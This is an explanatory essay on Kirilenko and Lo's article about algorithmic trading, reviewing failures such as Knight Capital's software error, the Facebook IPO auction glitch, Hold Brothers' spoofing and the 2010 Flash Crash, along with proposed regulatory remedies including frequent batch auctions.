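# Kirilenko and Lo's "Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law": automated trading, its failures and its regulation

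## What does the article argue, and from which failures?

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of securities by computer. Mathematical models choose the trades, and telecommunications networks carry the orders to an exchange without a person handling each one. In *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, Kirilenko and Lo (2013) survey how algorithmic trading arose, what it improved and what went wrong. Andrei Kirilenko was chief economist of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, from 2010 to 2012, before becoming a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Andrew Lo, also an MIT professor, chaired AlphaSimplex Group, an investment firm.

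Moore's Law is the observation that computing power per dollar grows exponentially. Kirilenko and Lo say that finance has grown exponentially too. The value of the US stock market doubled every decade from 1929 to 2009. Trading in the shares of the Dow Jones index doubled every 7.5 years over that period, and was doubling every 2.9 years by the end of it. They contrast this growth with Murphy's Law, that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, and add the corollary that things go wrong "faster and bigger when computers are involved". They compare this to using a chainsaw, which clears brush faster than a handsaw and causes worse accidents.

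Kirilenko and Lo support the corollary with two further claims. First, risk controls that depend on human judgement work at human speed, so losses from a trading error can build up before anyone notices it. Second, checking outgoing orders takes time, and because the fastest firms earn the most, firms have a reason to drop the check. The main US law on exchanges dates from 1934 and has been patched for decades. Kirilenko and Lo want to keep the technology and redesign the rules, following four principles that they call Financial Regulation 2.0.

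### Orders, spreads and market makers

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book. A limit order offers to buy or sell at a stated price or better, and the book lists the limit orders still waiting. Here is an invented book for one stock:

| Waiting to buy | Waiting to sell |
|---|---|
| 300 shares at $10.00 | 200 shares at $10.02 |
| 500 shares at $9.99 | 400 shares at $10.03 |
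| 800 shares at $9.98 | 1,000 shares at $10.05 |

The spread is the gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, two cents here. A market maker tries to earn it by quoting both prices. If one customer sells the market maker 200 shares at $10.00 and another buys them at $10.02, the market maker makes $4. The customers have paid for immediacy, the ability to trade at once without waiting for someone to take the other side. But the business is risky. If the price drops to $9.90 before the second customer arrives, the market maker is down $20, as much as it earns from five such pairs of trades. Customers who know something the market maker doesn't are especially risky to trade with.

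Now suppose a fund wants 1,000 shares immediately. It gets 200 at $10.02, 400 at $10.03 and 400 at $10.05, and pays $10,036, which is $16 more than if every share had cost $10.02. Real funds trade hundreds of thousands of shares, and the extra cost grows with the size of the order. So a fund splits its large "parent" order into small "child" orders and sends them one after another, which gives new sellers time to arrive. In 1998 Dimitris Bertsimas and Lo worked out how to find the sequence with the lowest expected cost, given a model of how far each purchase moves the price. A computer can do this for a whole portfolio at once, much better than a human trader can.

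### How trading became automatic

Kirilenko and Lo trace the rise of algorithmic trading to five developments, including execution of this kind. The first was quantitative finance, which began in 1952 when Harry Markowitz showed how to compute an investor's best mix of risky assets. The necessary trades are the difference between that mix and the current one. For 5,000 stocks, the method needs about 12.5 million covariances (measures of how two stocks move together). In the 1970s, Barr Rosenberg's factor model, which ties all stocks to a few dozen common influences, cut the number of unknowns to about 256,000. Index funds came next and turned investing into a rule that a machine could follow. Then came computerised arbitrage, buying an asset where it is cheap and selling the same or a near-identical one where it is expensive. Automated execution and market making followed. The most recent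 is high-frequency trading, in which firms trade automatically at very high speed and volume and hold positions only briefly. Kirilenko and Lo cite an estimate that such firms accounted for 40 to 60 percent of all trading in shares, derivatives and the main currencies.

The article's best evidence on whether automated trading improved markets comes from the New York Stock Exchange, which in 2003 introduced "autoquoting", an automatic feed of improved prices. Algorithmic traders benefited because they could read changes in the order book faster than people could. The exchange's official market makers kept the same privileges and duties, so the change was close to an experiment on algorithmic trading alone. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found that spreads narrowed, quoted prices carried more information, and market makers lost less to better-informed customers.

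The evidence on the fastest traders is less favorable. Matthew Baron, Jonathan Brogaard and Kirilenko studied high-frequency traders in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, and found that they earned large and persistent profits at very little risk. These firms generally did not act as market makers, who leave orders in the book for others to trade against, though their defenders often describe them as the new market makers. The most profitable ones mainly took liquidity, which means they traded against orders already waiting, as the fund in the example did when it bought 1,000 shares at once.

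These findings are compatible, because spreads can narrow for everyone while a few very fast firms collect money from slower ones. Taking liquidity also isn't obviously harmful, since an aggressive trader may bring prices into line sooner. But the first study covers one exchange in 2003 and the second covers one futures contract, and neither measures how automated markets behave when something goes wrong. For that, Kirilenko and Lo turn to case histories.

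### Failures of three kinds

Kirilenko and Lo describe five failures in order of date. The largest was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Grouping the other four by cause is more useful. Software was at fault at Knight Capital and in two botched share offerings, which count as one case. At Hold Brothers the software worked, but the people using it were cheating. In August 2007, several of the most successful hedge funds in the world suffered record losses even though, as far as anyone has shown, no program malfunctioned and nobody cheated. Testing can catch bugs and enforcement can deter cheating, but neither helps much when every part of the system is working.

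### Knight Capital: a bug

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its computers flooded the market with unintended orders. Kirilenko and Lo put the loss at $457.6 million, enough to wipe out the firm's capital. They could say little about the cause beyond a faulty software installation. Later in 2013, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, published the details in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

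The fault lay in the program that received parent orders and sent out child orders. It contained an old function called Power Peg, with a counter that stopped child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, and reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

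When the programme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so the server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions worth $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

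People at Knight could have stopped the failure. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. The firm's risk monitor did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC (2013), which fined it a further $12 million.

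This illustrates the corollary very clearly, since a clerk who forgot that an order was full might repeat it a few times before somebody objected. Kirilenko and Lo also attribute Knight's fall to the technological arms race between exchanges and automated brokers for customers' orders, which seems only partly right. Competition did set the timetable. The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, less than a month before it began, and Knight, which had opposed the programme in writing, wanted to be ready to trade in it. But a firm under no pressure could also have left dead code on a live server and installed software without a review.

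### BATS and Facebook: software that could not finish

On 23 March 2012, BATS Global Markets, which ran the third-largest stock exchange in the United States, offered its own shares to the public on that exchange. They opened at $15.25 and within a second and a half were trading at less than a tenth of a cent. A bug had sent every stock with a ticker symbol from A to BFZZZ, including BATS's own, into an infinite loop, a set of instructions that repeats endlessly. The company suspended trading in its stock and cancelled the offering.

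Facebook's offering followed on Nasdaq on 18 May 2012. (The article's introduction places it in March, but its later account has the right date.) A new stock starts trading with an auction, in which a program gathers all the orders and computes one opening price. Nasdaq let customers change their orders until the last moment, so after each calculation the program checked whether anyone had cancelled an order in the meantime and, if so, started again. According to the SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News, enough cancellations could keep the program calculating and checking for ever.

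Engineers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Nasdaq's program could normally finish before another cancellation arrived because, by Kirilenko and Lo's account, it needed less than 40 microseconds (millionths of a second) to find a price. That day it took up to five milliseconds, over a hundred times as long. Suppose cancellations arrive at random, one every two milliseconds on average. A 40-microsecond calculation then finishes before the next cancellation 98 times in 100, and a five-millisecond calculation only about 8 times in 100. The law firm Seward & Kissel puts the usual time at one to two milliseconds, which would make the slowdown much milder. Its figures for order volume are probably more revealing, since Nasdaq had tested its systems with up to 40,000 orders and received more than 496,000.

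Nasdaq then made matters worse. The SEC (2013) found that executives had a few lines of code removed and decided to go ahead without understanding the root cause. At 11:30, half an hour late, Nasdaq switched to a backup of the auction program, according to Computerwoche's *Nasdaq's Facebook glitch came from race conditions*. The backup used a calculation from 11:11 and ignored everything that had come in since. More than 38,000 orders therefore missed the auction, and about 30,000 of them sat in the system for over two hours while their owners could not tell whether they had bought Facebook shares. Kirilenko and Lo report estimates that the episode cost traders $100 million. Nasdaq paid a $10 million penalty.

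"Bug" is a slightly loose word here, because the program did what its designers had specified. The specification failed under a load they had not tested, and the SEC calls this a "design limitation". Kirilenko and Lo conclude from the two offerings that selling shares to the public, which companies have done since 1602 without needing much technology, had by 2012 become a hard technical problem even for firms whose whole business was trading technology. Two failures in two months are limited evidence, but these were the firms one would have expected to get it right.

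### Hold Brothers: malice at machine speed

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so as to mislead others about supply or demand. When a trader stacks up several such orders at successive prices, the usual name is layering. In September 2012 the SEC (2012) charged Hold Brothers, a New York broker, with letting overseas traders do this through its accounts from January 2009 to September 2010. Kirilenko and Lo reproduce one episode from the SEC's order, in the shares of a company with the ticker GWW. All of it took place in the second after 11:08:55 in the morning:

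| Seconds after 11:08:55 | What happened | Best buying price | Best selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 0.152 | – | $101.27 | $101.37 |
| 0.152 | The trader offers 1,000 shares at $101.34 | $101.27 | $101.34 |
| 0.164 to 0.323 | She places eleven orders to buy 2,600 shares in all, at $101.29 to $101.33 | rises to $101.33 | $101.34 |
| by 0.333 | Other traders have bought all 1,000 of her shares at $101.34 | | |
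| 0.932 | She cancels all her open buy orders | | |
| 0.991 | The quotes return to where they began | $101.27 | $101.37 |

Only the order to sell was genuine. The eleven orders to buy made it look as if demand had jumped, and with the best buying price at $101.33, paying $101.34 seemed reasonable. Without them, she would have received $101.27 a share by selling immediately to the highest bidder, so the trick earned her an extra seven cents a share, or about $70. The buyers were left with shares for which the best genuine bid was $101.27.

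The sequence took 839 milliseconds, and Kirilenko and Lo point out that no human could have carried it out by hand. Speed also made such small sums worth stealing. The two offshore companies whose accounts the traders used gave up more than $1.25 million in the settlement, which would take about 18,000 repetitions at $70 each.

Still, the SEC's account largely describes an old kind of misconduct, in which executives knew of e-mails and other signs of manipulation and failed to investigate. Kirilenko and Lo write that the guilty parties were permanently barred from the securities industry, but the SEC's announcement gives bars of two years for the firm's president and three years for two other executives. The $5.9 million in fines that Kirilenko and Lo cite combines more than $2.5 million imposed by the SEC with $3.4 million by the exchanges and FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority,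 which supervises US brokers.

### August 2007: everything worked

Between Monday 6 and Thursday 9 August 2007, some of the most consistently successful hedge funds lost more than they ever had. One Highbridge fund was down 18 percent for the month by the Wednesday, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. The funds affected were mostly "market-neutral" funds, which used models to pick hundreds of stocks to own and hundreds to sell short (to borrow and sell in the hope of buying them back cheaper). The two groups of stocks were supposed to offset each other when the overall market moved. The market hardly moved on the Tuesday and Wednesday, when the heavy losses began.

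Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, proposed the Unwind Hypothesis, that one or more large funds of this type had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgage-related credit. These funds sold the stocks they owned, which pushed those prices down, and bought back the stocks they had sold short, which pushed those prices up. Other funds held much the same positions, so they lost money on both the stocks they owned and the stocks they had shorted. Many traded with borrowed money and had to cut their positions as losses mounted, which moved prices further in the same directions and forced still more funds to cut theirs.

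No fund would show its books, so Khandani and Lo tested the idea on a stand-in. They simulated a simple strategy that each day buys yesterday's losers and sells yesterday's winners, with the weight of each stock set by

weight = −(stock's return yesterday − average return yesterday) ÷ number of stocks.

If three stocks returned +3, 0 and −3 percent, the strategy sells the first short, ignores the second and buys an equal amount of the third. It makes money when these price moves reverse and loses money when they continue. A forced sale by funds with similar holdings would make them continue, so the strategy's losses can be used to detect such sales.

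It had also become less profitable, which matters for the size of the damage. Its average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007 as competitors crowded in, and a fund that wanted to keep up its earnings had to borrow more. Khandani and Lo therefore assumed positions worth eight times the fund's capital:

| August 2007 | Simulated return |
|---|---|
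| Tuesday 7 | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +23.67% |

Friday is the most informative day because prices rebounded, as one would expect once forced selling ends. If the models had stopped working, or the stocks had really changed in value, there would have been no reason for prices to recover. The simulated fund lost only 1.72 percent over the whole week, so managers who could hold their positions came through almost unharmed, while those who prudently cut risk on the Wednesday or Thursday locked in their losses up to that point.

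A follow-up paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), used records of individual trades to date the selling more closely. The selling seems to have started in July, with a short burst on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. Khandani and Lo infer that market makers also pulled back from 8 August, which left fewer buyers to absorb what the funds were selling. All of this evidence is indirect, and they call their hypotheses tentative in both papers. In the first, they remarked that some people in the industry already knew the answer, but they took this back in the second because those people may not have seen the wider picture either. The case for a sudden forced sale looks good from the price record alone, but who sold, and why, remains a guess.

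It is harder to say how much of the blame belongs to computers. Kirilenko and Lo write that algorithmic trading greatly magnifies such chain reactions, but they also note that the same spiral of forced sales ruined Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that traded mainly in bonds, in 1998, and that the essential ingredients in both 1998 and 2007 were borrowed money and crowded positions. Quantitative methods added to the crowding, because funds that fitted their models to the same price history, and often used the same commercial risk software, arrived at similar portfolios without consulting one another. The simulated stock strategy showed no sign of strain in August 1998, but in 2007 it suffered losses from trouble that probably began in the credit markets.

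## What caused the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010?

The Flash Crash hit the whole US share market and was over in about half an hour, whereas the losses of August 2007 built up over four days and mostly stayed within one group of funds. Kirilenko and Lo call the crash a systemic event, meaning a failure that spreads beyond one firm or market to the financial system. They take much of their account from a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, published in September 2010. The staffs attributed the crash to four things that reinforced one another, rather than to a single cause: an automated selling program, high-frequency traders (HFTs) who passed contracts back and forth, arbitrage between futures and shares, and placeholder prices that market makers kept in the order books. Other researchers have since disputed parts of this, and in 2015 US prosecutors accused a trader of contributing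 to the crash.

### Thirty-three minutes

Share prices had been falling all day on worries about Greek government debt. Liquidity, the ease with which a large amount can change hands without moving the price much, was getting thin. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The company owned shares, and the sale was a hedge that would pay off if they fell. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, identify it as Waddell & Reed. No trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in one day since the start of the year. (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, quote the staffs with "[CT]", for Central time, inserted after 2:32. That is a slip for Eastern time, since their own statistics begin the fall at 1:32 Central.)

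The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long it took. At first, the buyers included HFTs and other intermediaries, investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs who sold shares at the same time. After about ten minutes, according to Kirilenko and Lo, the HFTs held as many contracts as they were willing to hold and began selling too. From 2:41 to 2:45 the E-mini fell about 3 percent.

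The "hot potato" trading came at the end of the fall. By the staffs' count, HFTs traded more than 27,000 contracts in the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, about half of the market's total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28, the order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, halted trading for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to prevent chains of stop orders, which are orders to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. For the E-mini, it was triggered when such a chain would have moved the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new price. CME Group, which owns the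 exchange, reported that the best bid at the reopening was 1,056.50 and that the price reached 1,097 within three minutes, a gain of nearly 4 percent.

Many individual shares reached their most extreme prices after the futures had begun to recover. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. The one-cent price was a stub quote, a placeholder that a market maker posts without wanting to trade at it. Stub quotes are normally harmless because better bids are filled first. But on 6 May the better bids had vanished, and small investors' stop orders kept triggering sales at whatever price was available. Buy orders also met stub quotes, and someone paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those securities' 2:40 prices. By 3:08 the E-mini was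 almost back to its level before the drop.

Kirilenko and Lo write that the Dow Jones index suffered its largest intraday point decline ever. Others rank the day's maximum loss of 998.5 points second, and Aldrich and colleagues repeat the claim that the decline was the greatest within one hour. Percentages are a better measure than points, and the loss was about 9 percent, compared with more than 22 percent on 19 October 1987. The Dow was already down by more than 300 points at 2:42. Lo (2016), in *Moore’s Law vs. Murphy’s Law in the financial system*, puts the plunge itself at 600 points in five minutes.

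### A selling rule tied to volume

A program that sells a fixed share of volume sells little when few people are trading, but it can also sell more when demand hasn't risen, because volume doesn't measure how many people want to buy. Suppose the share is 9 percent and 20,000 contracts trade in one minute. The program should sell 1,800 in the next. If volume rises to 100,000, it should sell 9,000, even if the extra 80,000 come only from HFTs passing the same contracts to one another.

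Moderate reselling of the program's contracts makes it sell somewhat faster, but only very intense reselling makes its sales keep accelerating. Suppose, again for illustration, that everyone else trades 20,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does. If nobody resells the program's contracts, its sales settle at about 2,000 a minute, slightly above 1,800 because its own trades count as volume. If each contract it sells changes hands five times in all, its sales settle at about 3,300 a minute, and if each changes hands ten times, they rise towards 18,000. Above eleven times, they never settle, and the program sells faster every minute until it has nothing left.

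The program's selling appears to have sped up a great deal. On the three days before the crash, about 5,900 E-minis traded in an average minute. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 a minute and needed well over two hours to finish. It actually sold about 35,000 in the thirteen and a half minutes before the pause, or 2,600 a minute. Some of the extra volume must have come from nervous traders, so the feedback can't explain all of the increase. The most frantic hot-potato trading also came only seconds before the pause, which left little time for it to raise the program's sales.

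Intermediaries could absorb only a small part of sales this large. Kirilenko and colleagues found that HFTs and market makers together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts on 6 May or the three days before. The program set out to sell more than twelve times that many. Most of the rest went to traders who probably bought E-minis and sold shares to offset them.

When trading paused, the program still had more than half of its 75,000 contracts to sell, and the price rose while it sold them. The crash ended because buyers returned, which suggests that the program's sales were not enough on their own to push the price down, and that the shortage of buyers mattered at least as much as the size of the order.

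### Did high-frequency traders change their behavior?

Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun had records of every regular E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May, with codes for the buying and selling accounts. There were over 15,000 accounts, and no official list of who was a market maker, so they classified accounts by what they did on 3, 4 and 5 May. To count as an intermediary, an account had to:

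- trade at least 10 contracts on one of the days;
- end the day, on average, with a net position of no more than 5 percent of its trading volume;
- keep its holdings during the day close to that final position, typically within 0.5 percent of its volume.

An intermediary that traded 10,000 contracts a day could therefore end the day holding at most about 500, and its holdings could stray from that closing position by only about 50. The 16 intermediaries with the most trades became "High Frequency Traders" (HFTs) and the others "Market Makers". About 15 HFTs and 189 Market Makers were active on an average day. The HFTs took part in about 34 percent of volume and the Market Makers in 10 percent. Accounts kept their labels on 6 May however they behaved that day. A definition that required small holdings during the crash would have excluded any HFT that broke its usual pattern.

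The researchers then compared each group's change in holdings, second by second, with the price changes in that second and the twenty before it. On ordinary days HFTs bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, while Market Makers did the reverse, as textbook market makers should. During the fall on 6 May, the HFTs' pattern hardly changed. Only the price coefficient for moves four seconds earlier shifted significantly. The slower Market Makers' pattern did change, and the staffs had also found that fewer of them were active during parts of the crash.

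The 2017 paper describes the same trades as the 2013 article, although the two accounts seem to conflict. In the 2013 article, HFTs hit a limit and sold "quickly and aggressively" at the worst moment. Kirilenko and colleagues also report in the 2017 paper that HFTs aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further, while Market Makers held on to their contracts until after the pause. The 2017 paper adds that HFTs trade like this every day. From 3 to 5 May, they accounted for about 34 percent of the liquidity-taking sales at the best bid, but for 55 percent of the last 100 contracts sold before that bid ran out. This habit costs slower traders a little money when the order book is full, but on 6 May the book was nearly empty, and the habit would have used up some of the last bids.

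So the HFTs could have made things worse without panicking, which weakens the "no change in behavior" defence. Their 2,000 contracts were small beside the 35,000 that the program had sold by then. But the study covers only completed trades, so it can't show whether HFTs cancelled bids or stopped posting them, and withdrawing bids can be enough to leave a market short of buyers.

### Did arbitrage spread the fall or break down?

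Kirilenko and Lo argue that arbitrage spread the fall from futures to shares. As the E-mini became cheap, arbitrageurs bought it and at the same time sold either SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the S&P 500 shares, or the shares themselves. These sales pushed share prices down. The arbitrage also helped the fund company that was selling futures, because it let the company reach everyone willing to buy shares.

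In a third paper, *The Flash Crash* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the damage came when this connection failed. Without arbitrageurs, the fund company could sell only to buyers within the E-mini market, and there were too few of them. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen says that prices of the same stock on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash. When the gap between the E-mini and SPY was widest, a trader could buy the E-mini for over 1 percent less than the selling price of SPY, but nobody was taking this profit of more than $500 on a contract worth about $50,000. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund company's trading records, estimate that it lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling too cheaply, and Yueshen calls it a victim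 of the crash.

Menkveld and Yueshen found in their records that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade at once against whatever bids are there. This contradicts the argument by Nanex, a market data company, that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it less likely to have caused the crash.

The two accounts of arbitrage could both be right if arbitrage worked early and failed later. The E-mini and SPY each fell about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:45, which is hard to explain if nothing connected them, but a gap between their prices could still have opened afterwards. The accounts do conflict over whether arbitrage broke down before or after prices fell steeply. If it broke down before, arbitrage protected the market while it lasted, and slowing it down would be the wrong remedy. But Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive",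 and fast-moving prices could also have scared arbitrageurs away, in which case the breakdown was partly a result of the crash.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing the E-mini market. Its affidavit, which Lo quotes, describes an automated program that kept large sell orders in the E-mini book from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern time on 6 May. These made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the book. The price fell 3.61 percent over that period, and Sarao made about $879,000 that day. Lo wrote that the charges had changed the account of the crash. He thought it plausible that fake orders had added to an imbalance that was already overwhelming the market makers.

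In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to two of the 22 counts in his indictment, one of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He admitted placing thousands of spoof orders between January 2009 and April 2014 and gaining at least $12.8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (*United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*). In January 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them catch others (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

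Sarao's conviction establishes that he was a spoofer, but Aldrich and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash. They rebuilt the E-mini order book to the millisecond, ten price levels deep on each side. Sell orders did pile up in the hour before the crash, as the government said, but only at prices well away from the market. Across a variety of days, they found little or no relationship between such distant imbalances and where the price went next. Terrence Hendershott, one of the economists behind the autoquoting study, had suggested in an affidavit for the CFTC that these imbalances do predict price moves.

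The timing and history also suggest that Sarao wasn't the main cause. His program stopped at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he spoofed for five years with only one Flash Crash. But his spoofing may still have contributed. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some trading algorithms may have reacted to imbalances deep in the order book and so frightened other traders out of the market. Nobody outside the firms knows what those algorithms were doing.

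### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of the proposed explanations are compatible. An unusually large seller entered a market short of buyers, intermediaries with little room for more contracts sold some of those they held, and prices in different markets diverged. Sarao's orders may have made buyers slightly scarcer. Any of these factors could have been necessary for a crash of that size without being enough to cause it. Aldrich and colleagues found the CFTC and SEC staffs' explanation consistent with the data, though they don't claim it is the only possible one. In their simulation, a large sale in an unsettled market produces a similar crash without any spoofing. Of the proposed causes, the selling program in a thin market has the most evidence to support it.

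Accounts of the crash differ on whether distant sell orders move prices, when arbitrage stopped working, and what started the recovery. The staffs credited the five-second pause, and prices turned almost as soon as it ended. Aldrich and colleagues found that the public data feed changed at nearly the same time. Since the crash began, it had been reporting some SPY trades later and later, so traders were seeing old prices mixed in with new ones. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label those trades as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again, or the delay may have been a side effect of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary and allow that the pause may have been needed for the feed to correct itself.

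### Later flash crashes

On 15 October 2014, something similar happened in US Treasury bonds, one of the largest and safest markets in the world, except that prices rose sharply. Yields move opposite to prices, and shortly after 9:33 a.m. the ten-year yield fell 0.15 percentage points to 1.86 percent, then recovered within ten minutes. Its range for the whole day was 0.35 points, which Lo describes as a seven-sigma event, meaning seven standard deviations from normal. There was no obvious equivalent of the 75,000-contract order. Six months later the Federal Reserve Bank of New York still had not determined the cause, and it was unclear whether automated firms had deepened the swing by switching off their systems or had limited it.

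In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and share prices plunged and recovered. On 24 August 2015, many exchange-traded funds traded at prices far from the value of their holdings. Lo wrote in 2016 that technological breakdowns in finance seemed to be coming at an accelerating rate, but he listed cases rather than counting them. The economists Gao and Mizrach counted breakdowns in the trading of US shares from 1993 to 2011. They found some in every year, and no unusual number in 2010. Apart from the financial crisis, breakdowns became less frequent after new trading rules in the mid-2000s. Their data end before the Treasury episode, so they can't rule out a later increase, but they show that sudden breakdowns were already happening when people still handled much of the trading.

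## What new rules did the authors propose, and what have regulators done?

Kirilenko and Lo start from what it costs intermediaries to supply immediacy, which requires them to be in the market all day. In Sanford Grossman and Merton Miller's 1988 framework, the best way to organise a market depends on how this cost compares with what immediacy is worth to everyone else. Automation cut the cost drastically, so the supply of immediacy rose sharply. But most of the net benefit went to firms that could afford the best technology, and smaller investors came to suspect that those firms were exploiting them.

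Kirilenko and Lo also argue that making each firm's software more reliable won't make the market safe, because firms' individually sound decisions can combine into a fragile system, as happened among the hedge funds in August 2007. They therefore want regulators to redesign and supervise the system as a whole.

### Five remedies that they find insufficient

Doing nothing would let intermediaries cut their costs further and supply more immediacy, but it would probably not satisfy investors who doubt that the market is fair and orderly. Banning high-frequency trading might make markets more orderly for a while, but it could reduce liquidity because trading platforms have come to depend on high-frequency firms. Kirilenko and Lo also find it hard to call a market fairer after the government has expelled some of its members.

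Regulators could instead give high-frequency firms the duties of official market makers, which would stop them from leaving when others need them most. The firms would then need more capital and would face compliance and legal costs in each market they served, so some might stop making markets. Forcing all trades to happen at fixed intervals would concentrate the supply of immediacy at those moments. Kirilenko and Lo say that judging that idea would require knowing how much immediacy different investors want and what they would pay for it.

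The last remedy is a small tax on every transaction, often called a Tobin tax. It would end high-frequency trading wherever it applied, but it would also make hedging expensive. A bank that sells an option protects itself by repeatedly trading the underlying shares as their price moves. If the bank trades $1 million of shares a day for 250 days, a 0.1 percent tax costs it $250,000. Traders can also move abroad, as they did when Sweden taxed trading in the 1980s. Kirilenko and Lo expected eleven EU countries to introduce such a tax on 1 January 2014. No joint tax took effect then, although France and Italy have their own taxes on share purchases.

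These drawbacks are all plausible, but Kirilenko and Lo don't quantify them. Their case against fixed intervals relies heavily on the fact that most markets that used to hold periodic auctions, including many European stock exchanges in the 1990s, have switched to continuous trading. They take this as a sign that customers prefer it.

### The case for batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose a return to auctions, held very frequently, for example every tenth of a second. They found that the prices of the E-mini and SPY move together almost perfectly over an hour or a minute but are almost uncorrelated over a millisecond, because one market always reacts slightly before the other. The fastest trader can buy in the lagging market and sell in the other.

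From 2005 to 2011, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Competition raised the speed a firm needed to capture them but didn't reduce the profit available, which Budish and colleagues estimated at roughly $75 million a year for this pair alone. One company spent an estimated $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon made it obsolete.

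Suppose a market maker is offering SPY at $100.00 when the E-mini jumps and SPY becomes worth $100.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while nine other firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker has a one in ten chance of canceling in time and otherwise loses five cents a share. Market makers recover such losses by quoting wider spreads, so ordinary investors pay for the race.

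In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a tenth of a second and then matches them all at a single price. The market maker usually has time to cancel its old offer. If the offer is still there, the nine buyers must outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $100.05 and leaves little profit. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals benefits from its speed only when the news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond before the auction, which happens one time in a thousand.

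This makes the inference from history look weak. An investor who disliked waiting for the next auction in the 1990s may not mind waiting a tenth of a second. Exchanges also choose the format, and they may profit from the race. According to a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, which summarises a talk by Budish, stock exchanges earn money from data and speed rather than from trading fees, and this affects their incentive to change the design. The inference also fits poorly with Kirilenko and Lo's own diagnosis that sensible choices by individual firms can add up to a bad system. If they can, the resulting system isn't good evidence of what investors want.

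Still, batch auctions address the race for speed much better than they address crashes. Budish and colleagues expect them to make markets deeper, which would help somewhat in a crash, but on 6 May 2010 a very large seller traded for many minutes in a market short of buyers. Auctions can also fail, as Nasdaq's did when Facebook shares began trading. A frequent batch auction should avoid that fault because the exchange closes each batch before it computes the price.

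### Financial Regulation 2.0 and the rules closest to it

Kirilenko and Lo offer four design principles rather than draft rules, so what follows for a trading firm is partly a matter of interpretation.

- **Systems-engineered.** Regulators should treat an automated market as a complex system of software, hardware and people, and promote the methods that nuclear power, manufacturing and transport use to manage complexity. A trading firm would have to test new programs together with the old ones, control how staff install them and plan for their failure.
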